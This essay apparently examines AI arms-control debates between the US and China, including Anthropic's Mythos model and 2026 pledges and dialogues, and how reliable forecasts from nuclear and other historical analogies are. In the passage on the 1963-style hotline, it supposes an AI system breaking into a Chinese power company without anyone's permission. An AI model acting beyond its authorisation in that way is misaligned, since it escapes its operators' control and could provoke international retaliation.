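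Anthropic's model Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, in a way that would give an attacker full control. Anthropic limited access to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their systems. The company expected others to match the model within six to eighteen months.

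Ferguson compares that interval to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. He thinks China has good reason to fear a cyberattack while it is behind, and that it might respond by taking control of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China might manage this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to use force. He believes such a crisis is closer than most experts assume, but his evidence is mainly his reading of how Xi Jinping should see the situation.

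He argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, needs to negotiate before it catches up, because it is vulnerable now and American leaders show less restraint than Truman did. He thinks the United States needs a deal too. It has spent more on debt interest than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran has used up weapons that will take a long time to replace.

But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and Stalin responded by building a bomb. Ferguson explains why China should want limits but says less about why it would trust the United States to observe them. Still, China already has nuclear weapons, so it can negotiate with less fear for its survival than Stalin had. A deal to keep Mythos-level models from criminals would also require China to reveal less than the Baruch Plan required of the Soviets.

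His second proposal is that American companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals and adversaries are certain to use them. This might reduce cybercrime, but rivals learn a lot about each other's progress by testing public models. If the best systems stayed inside a few companies, Chinese officials would have to guess more about what the Americans had.

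### Moving limits and useful machines

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has no equivalent of getting the bomb. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat it. The value of AI, they write, is "continuous, not binary". A treaty against Mythos-level models would therefore set an arbitrary cutoff that would soon be out of date.

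Negotiations may be too slow to restrain a race for AI. The SALT I talks took thirty months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 180-fold in the same time. The two governments could adjust a treaty's limits as models improve, but they would have to agree on each adjustment.

Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. A state could be confident in its nuclear deterrent and still want better AI for its economy, intelligence agencies and army. Limits on warheads took nothing away from hospitals or factories, but a general limit on AI would deprive them of useful tools even if every state complied.

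Verification is also harder for AI, because satellite images show how many missile silos a country has but not what a data centre is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly for this reason. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

These objections are strong against a general cap on AI but weaker against narrow promises. A confident government gives up very little by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches. Both governments could also refuse to publish models that help people make biological weapons, and outsiders could test the models they did publish. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* suggests borrowing something broader from the NPT, the moral stigma that helped discourage the spread of nuclear weapons.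 Such a norm would take time to develop, but it wouldn't depend on finding every hidden computer.

### Pledges in September 2026

By September 2026 some company leaders were calling for restraint. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI. But Anthropic and OpenAI promised only to admit the evaluators, who may reveal that a model is dangerous but can't make a company slow down.

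A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The US government could solve this problem by binding all the companies at once, but it has preferred voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order that asks some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's provisions, which include internal controls, an external auditor and a board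 committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It might make companies more careful, but it gives China little reason to slow down.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China used just "AI" in its statement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

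In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Their military officials had met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that this was the working group's first meeting and that the Americans gave no details of specific agreements.

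These steps are more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than like SALT. A hotline doesn't limit weapons, but it can stop an accident from becoming a war. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's permission, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The channel would be more useful if each side had already shown the other how it investigates such failures.

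A channel also helps only if both governments keep using it. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they rarely used it afterwards.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said they should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to a Chinese state report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but their dispute over chips was still unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced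 chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported. Washington was offering to discuss safety while working to keep China behind, much as Moscow had accused it of doing to the Soviet Union with the Baruch Plan.

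## How reliable are forecasts drawn from historical analogies?

The failure of the Baruch Plan may help explain why Chinese officials distrust American proposals on AI. Predicting that China will respond as Stalin did is riskier, because it assumes that the two cases share whatever made Stalin reject the plan. Some earlier forecasts based on historical analogies are old enough to check against what happened.

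### When would the Soviets have a bomb?

General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. In December 1945 he told an audience in Washington that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. Houghton (2014) reports in *(W)Archives* that President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

Several physicists expected the Soviets to build an atomic bomb much sooner. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that they might need six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that five would be enough, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) collects other guesses, including some scientists' predictions that it would take until 1970. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August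 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 | 16 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 | 2 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | 2 |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | 1950–53 | 1 to 4 |
| An engineer in *Look* magazine | 1948 | 1954 | 5 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1940s | Mid- to late 1950s | At least 5 |

Groves reasoned from what the American project had needed. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. DuPont had also built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read said the workers there had let machinery "pound itself to death".

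On 1 June four industrialists gave evidence to the Interim Committee, which was planning America's postwar nuclear policy. Walter Carpenter of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse estimated that an electromagnetic plant to separate uranium would take them at least three years if captured Germans helped. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant would take at least ten years, half of that to develop the delicate barriers that filtered the uranium gas.

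None of these estimates is close to Groves's 20 years. Carpenter's was nearly right, since the Soviets made their first bomb from plutonium and tested it a little over four years later. Yet Houghton says Groves grew more confident in his own estimate as each man spoke. Groves seems to have paid more attention to their low opinion of Soviet industry than to their dates. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them every blueprint at the end of the war.

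Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had. But scientists who expected a quick Soviet bomb also reasoned from the American project. Time quoted one who pointed out that the United States had taken three years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield. The US government had since published the Smyth report, an official account of its methods. He concluded that other countries should need two to five years, and he was right.

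People drew forecasts of both two years and 20 years from the same precedent. Groves thought the size and skill of American industry had determined how fast the work went. The scientists put more weight on the time the Americans had spent finding out what would work. To show how hard the work would be to repeat, a naval officer connected with Los Alamos told a public meeting that his colleagues had solved one problem only because one scientist misunderstood another. A critic replied that foreign scientists could also misunderstand each other.

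The physicists Bethe and Seitz compared countries by their incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium. According to Time's *Science*, they thought almost any industrial nation could build a bomb without stealing anything because there was no essential secret. Espionage probably saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it they might have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, about when Bethe and Seitz expected. The forecast was accurate partly by luck, since Bethe and Seitz had no special knowledge of Soviet uranium mines.

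A bad forecast can also keep people from looking for the evidence that would correct it. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) argues that many American estimates of the Soviet atomic project rested entirely on American and German experience, without any information from the Soviet Union. American intelligence had judged the German atomic project correctly in 1944, but after the war the government dismantled much of the organisation that had done so. Officials saw no urgent need to rebuild it because they thought they had years to spare, and without it they had little chance of finding out that they were wrong.

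### Satellites, and the weapons of 2020

The 1946 RAND study that compared a satellite's effect to that of the atomic bomb also contained a satellite design. The engineers thought the United States could launch the satellite by 1951 for about $150 million.

RAND's 1946 report "Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship" predicted that the first satellite would cause a worldwide reaction comparable to that caused by the atomic bomb. Sputnik showed eleven years later that this was right. The report's projected launch date was wrong because it assumed that the government would pay for the project, which it did not. The comparison with the bomb was a poorer guide to what happened after the initial shock. Satellites eventually gave each superpower better information about the other's forces, and an analyst who had expected them to alter the balance of power as the bomb did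 would have missed this.

A single forecast may be right by luck, so larger collections are more informative. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, examined 81 predictions about the weapons of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted if someone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

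Predictions about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Richard Albright found the same pattern in an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of the rest did. Albright suggested that computers were already improving steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is encouraging for people who forecast AI capabilities, but it is weak evidence about the reliability of analogies, because extending a trend doesn't require a historical precedent.

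The score of 0.76 probably overstates how well the forecasters did. Kott and Perconti left out predictions too vague to judge, and they didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. They call the second omission perhaps a far more profound limitation than any other. A forecaster could get a perfect score by correctly predicting ten fairly safe inventions while missing the one that decides the next war.

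Kott and Perconti made other choices that may have lowered the score. They turned cautious statements, such as that a weapon might be possible if research went well, into flat predictions. They also included forecasts that nearly contradict each other, such as one that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and another that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles will have laser weapons. Such a pair will score about half on average, however well each forecaster reasoned.

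Success rates also depend on how strictly success is defined. Shannon Fye and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A five-year forecast therefore had to be right to within 18 months, and even Bethe and Seitz's forecast would have narrowly failed.

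Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear weapons and strategic issues, which is the most serious gap for questions of war and peace. Their result suggests that experts can often predict which machines will exist in 20 years, but it doesn't show that they can predict what governments will do with them. In 1845, for example, Palmerston was right that steamers could carry an army across the Channel, but France did not invade.

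### The cyber Pearl Harbor

Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" go back to at least 1991. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that the country could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack through computer networks that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

Governments have since used hacking constantly for spying, theft and disruption, but no publicly known attack has come close to Pearl Harbor. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 the Russian program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage later estimated at about $10 billion. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army relied on, but its missiles and artillery did far more harm.

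The Pearl Harbor analogy suggested that hackers would use surprise as Japan had in 1941. Japan attacked the American fleet to gain time to conquer territory, so a single heavy blow made some sense. Hackers can often gain more by staying hidden inside a network than by wrecking it. If they wreck it, the victim may repair it before anyone can exploit the damage. But Panetta gave no date, so his warning can't be proved wrong. AI models that are good at finding software flaws, such as Mythos, could still lead to the kind of attack he warned of.

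The political scientist Joseph Nye compared cyber conflict with nuclear weapons more carefully in 2011. He stressed their differences, repeating Martin Libicki's remark that losing computer networks might return a country to the economy of the 1990s, while nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age. He used nuclear history mainly to suggest how governments learn to live with a new technology. He expected them to learn slowly, and that prediction has held up well. He also suggested that arms control might begin with threats from third parties, such as criminals. That has worked less well so far, since Russia has rarely helped Western police catch the hackers who operate from its territory.

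### How past cases come to mind

In a review of earlier experiments, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report that people usually recall past cases that share surface features with the present one, such as similar people and places, rather than a similar chain of causes. Experts seem less prone to this than novices.

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether irrelevant details could change people's advice. He gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended stronger intervention.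 In his other experiments, sportswriters and football coaches also rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

Real officials may also rely on the wrong resemblance, even though they have more reason to think hard than students considering an imaginary war. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He argued that the Korean War influenced those decisions most. Seeing North Vietnam as another North Korea implied that the United States had to resist it, which helps explain why President Johnson intervened. The analogy also helps explain why he avoided the heaviest attacks on the North, since China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border.

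George Ball, the under-secretary of state, objected to the comparison with Korea in October 1964. In 1950, South Korea had a stable government and a United Nations mandate behind its defence, and it faced an open invasion by a regular army. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball was right, but listing the differences changed little because most of his colleagues already preferred the Korean precedent.

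Officials may decide first and choose a convenient precedent afterwards. Khong answered that they used the same analogies in private meetings, where they had less need to impress the public. This makes it more likely that the analogies influenced them, though officials in a meeting also want to persuade each other.

Analogies do help win over the public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. When the president justified it with a historical analogy, agreement that he had chosen the best strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than appeals to the president's gut feeling but no better than other reasoned arguments, such as expert advice.

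A leader can get this benefit whether or not the comparison is sound. Blair and colleagues mention that both Johnson and Vladimir Putin have justified their wars by pointing to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. They also cite the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits.

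Comparing two cases can help people see the principle they share. In the experiments of Gick and Holyoak (1983), people read a story about a problem and its solution, then tried to solve a different problem with the same principle. For example, they might read about a general who divides his army among several roads to reach a fortress, then have to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without burning the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Summarising a single story or seeing its principle set out rarely helped readers much, but those who read two stories often worked out the principle for themselves.

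### Structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) turned the use of past cases into a formal method. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, describes how each is like and unlike the situation, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome that best matches how it ended. The administrator then uses a fixed rule to derive a forecast, which in this study was the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

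They tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. They disguised most of the conflicts so that the experts would not recognise them. For each conflict, the experts chose one of three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
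| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who listed one case | 38% |
| Experts who listed two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Applying the rule to the experts' own evidence also gave more accurate forecasts than the experts did. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast differed from the rule's, the expert was right 25 per cent of the time and the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues didn't help, and people with five or more years' experience in managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less. In another study of conflict forecasts, described in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts were right 28 per cent of the time when they were very confident and 41 per cent when they weren't.

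These results are promising, but eight conflicts is a small sample. Most of the improvement came from two of them, the water dispute and a pay dispute in professional sport, where accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points. Across the other six, the average gain was about five points, and for the nurses' dispute the method did worse than unaided judgement. The 60 per cent figure is based on 23 forecasts. Experts who can recall several cases may also be more careful, and would have forecast better anyway. The published version (Green and Armstrong, 2007) gives the same main figures.

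The method is also less suited to AI than to pay disputes, because many people have taken part in several strikes but nobody has lived through the arrival of several technologies like the atomic bomb. A diplomat who has negotiated arms control treaties might have useful direct experience of one part of the problem, such as inspections. On the larger question of how AI will affect rivalry between great powers, forecasters will usually have only second-hand knowledge from books. In the study, forecasts based on second-hand knowledge were right 37 per cent of the time.

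The way a situation is described can also bias the forecast. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". When the target is described as an alarm, people will look for earlier alarms, many of which proved false. Similarly, people asked for precedents for "the AI arms race" will look for earlier arms races.

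### Why three famous cases give no base rate

A base rate is how often something happens across a whole class of cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum. The members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. This colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Their own project took eight years. The colleague's answer was useful because it included the failures as well as the successes.

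People choose steam power, the atomic bomb and spaceflight as precedents because they mattered, so these cases can't show how often a technology that looks important turns out to be important. Suppose 200 technologies have seemed likely to transform relations between great powers, and ten of them did. Suppose also that nine of those ten frightened their builders, as did 76 of the other 190. A technology from this group that frightened its builders would then have about an 11 per cent chance of being transformative, compared with 5 per cent for the group as a whole. Its resemblance to the bomb is evidence, but much weaker evidence than someone who has looked only at the famous cases would think.

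Memory makes this worse. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports experiments in which people asked to recall any example of an event chose one as untypical as people asked for an untypical one. Only the first group made extreme forecasts from their example, apparently because they didn't realise how unusual it was. The forecasts concerned their own feelings about future events, so the result may not carry over to wars, though the bomb is surely easier to remember than most weapons.

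Three technologies would be too few for a reliable forecast even if they had been picked at random. Suppose none of them led to a war between great powers, which is doubtful given the part railways played in 1914. If each such technology had a 63 per cent chance of causing one, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none of the three did. By the usual statistical standard, three cases without such a war therefore can't rule out a risk of almost two in three per technology.

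Analogies that produced bad forecasts are harder to find but easy to learn from. In the 1930s British planners used a few German air raids from the First World War to estimate that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties. By 1937 this had produced a forecast of 600,000 deaths in the first two months of a war. Bombing actually killed about 60,000 British civilians in almost six years of war. Fear of bombing, based partly on this faulty analogy, probably made British ministers more willing to give way at Munich, which later leaders often used as an analogy.

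In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year AI programme to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. American writers warned that Japan would take the lead in computing, and in 1983 the US Defense Department started its own programme, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. The Japanese programme ended without producing the machines people had feared, and the balance of power stayed the same.

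### Other uses of an analogy

Hatz reviewed work on AI and nuclear history, and her main finding is that an analogy can be useful without predicting anything. Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the writers she reviewed mostly use nuclear history in ways that don't depend on a close resemblance.

Some researchers borrow concepts, as Stafford and colleagues do when they combine theories of arms races and patent races. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy a less mature system sooner. Their argument depends on the model's assumptions, so it could be right even if AI had little else in common with nuclear weapons.

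Others look to history for warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. He argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind, leaving developers little time for that work. Such a warning needs less evidence than a forecast, because a single failure is enough to show that a method can fail.

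History can also make a bold proposal easier to discuss. American officials seriously considered giving an international authority control of all uranium, so a similar proposal for AI chips sounds less absurd. The precedent doesn't make the proposal more likely to work, but considering another option takes little effort.

Hatz's argument is convincing but limited. Her sample consists of works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations about AI, so it favours writers who thought the comparison worthwhile. She records how they used the analogy but doesn't test whether their lessons were correct. Borrowed concepts can also carry hidden assumptions. The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests that sabotage would be as certain as nuclear retaliation, which is what its supporters need to prove.

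The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that people often simplify the history before making comparisons. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and governments drew it through years of political and technical negotiation. Yet people contrast nuclear technology with AI by saying that only nuclear technology has a clear line. Supposed differences between the two technologies can therefore mislead as much as supposed similarities.

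### A more careful way to use a precedent

An adviser might tell a government that the first country to build a superintelligence will have a monopoly on it for about four years, because the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted that long. The adviser should first make the claim precise enough to check, for instance by estimating a 60 per cent chance that no rival will match the system on an agreed set of tests within three years.

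The next step is to ask people who disagree to suggest similar cases and write down the similarities and differences before they discuss a forecast. For example, the bomb and advanced AI both need expensive facilities and scarce materials, but a thief can copy a model's parameters, which Soviet spies couldn't do with plutonium.

The adviser then has to explain what caused the Soviets' four-year delay, which was mainly the work of making plutonium. If chips are the equivalent for AI, the leader's advantage should last only as long as its rival lacks enough of them. This is a better forecast than "four years" because the adviser can track the rival's chip supply.

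More cases would also make the adviser less certain. Britain answered the *Gloire*, and the United States answered Sputnik, much sooner. Japan's fifth-generation computer project produced nothing that rivals needed to catch up with. The adviser's estimate of the time needed to catch up would then range from a few months to several years, and would allow for the possibility that the feared system never arrives.

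Finally, the adviser should write down what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. For example, if a country with far fewer chips repeatedly matched the leader's best models within a few months, chips would not be the main obstacle. A fixed rule for revising the forecast would help, since the experts in Green and Armstrong's study often did worse when they departed from what their own cases implied.

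In June 1945 Groves had Carpenter's estimate that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build an atomic bomb, assuming they already had the basic plans. That September Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected with evidence that Moscow was spying on the atomic project. Anyone who had written down Carpenter's assumption would then have had good reason to take his estimate seriously, but three years later Groves was still telling magazine readers that the Soviets would need more than ten years.
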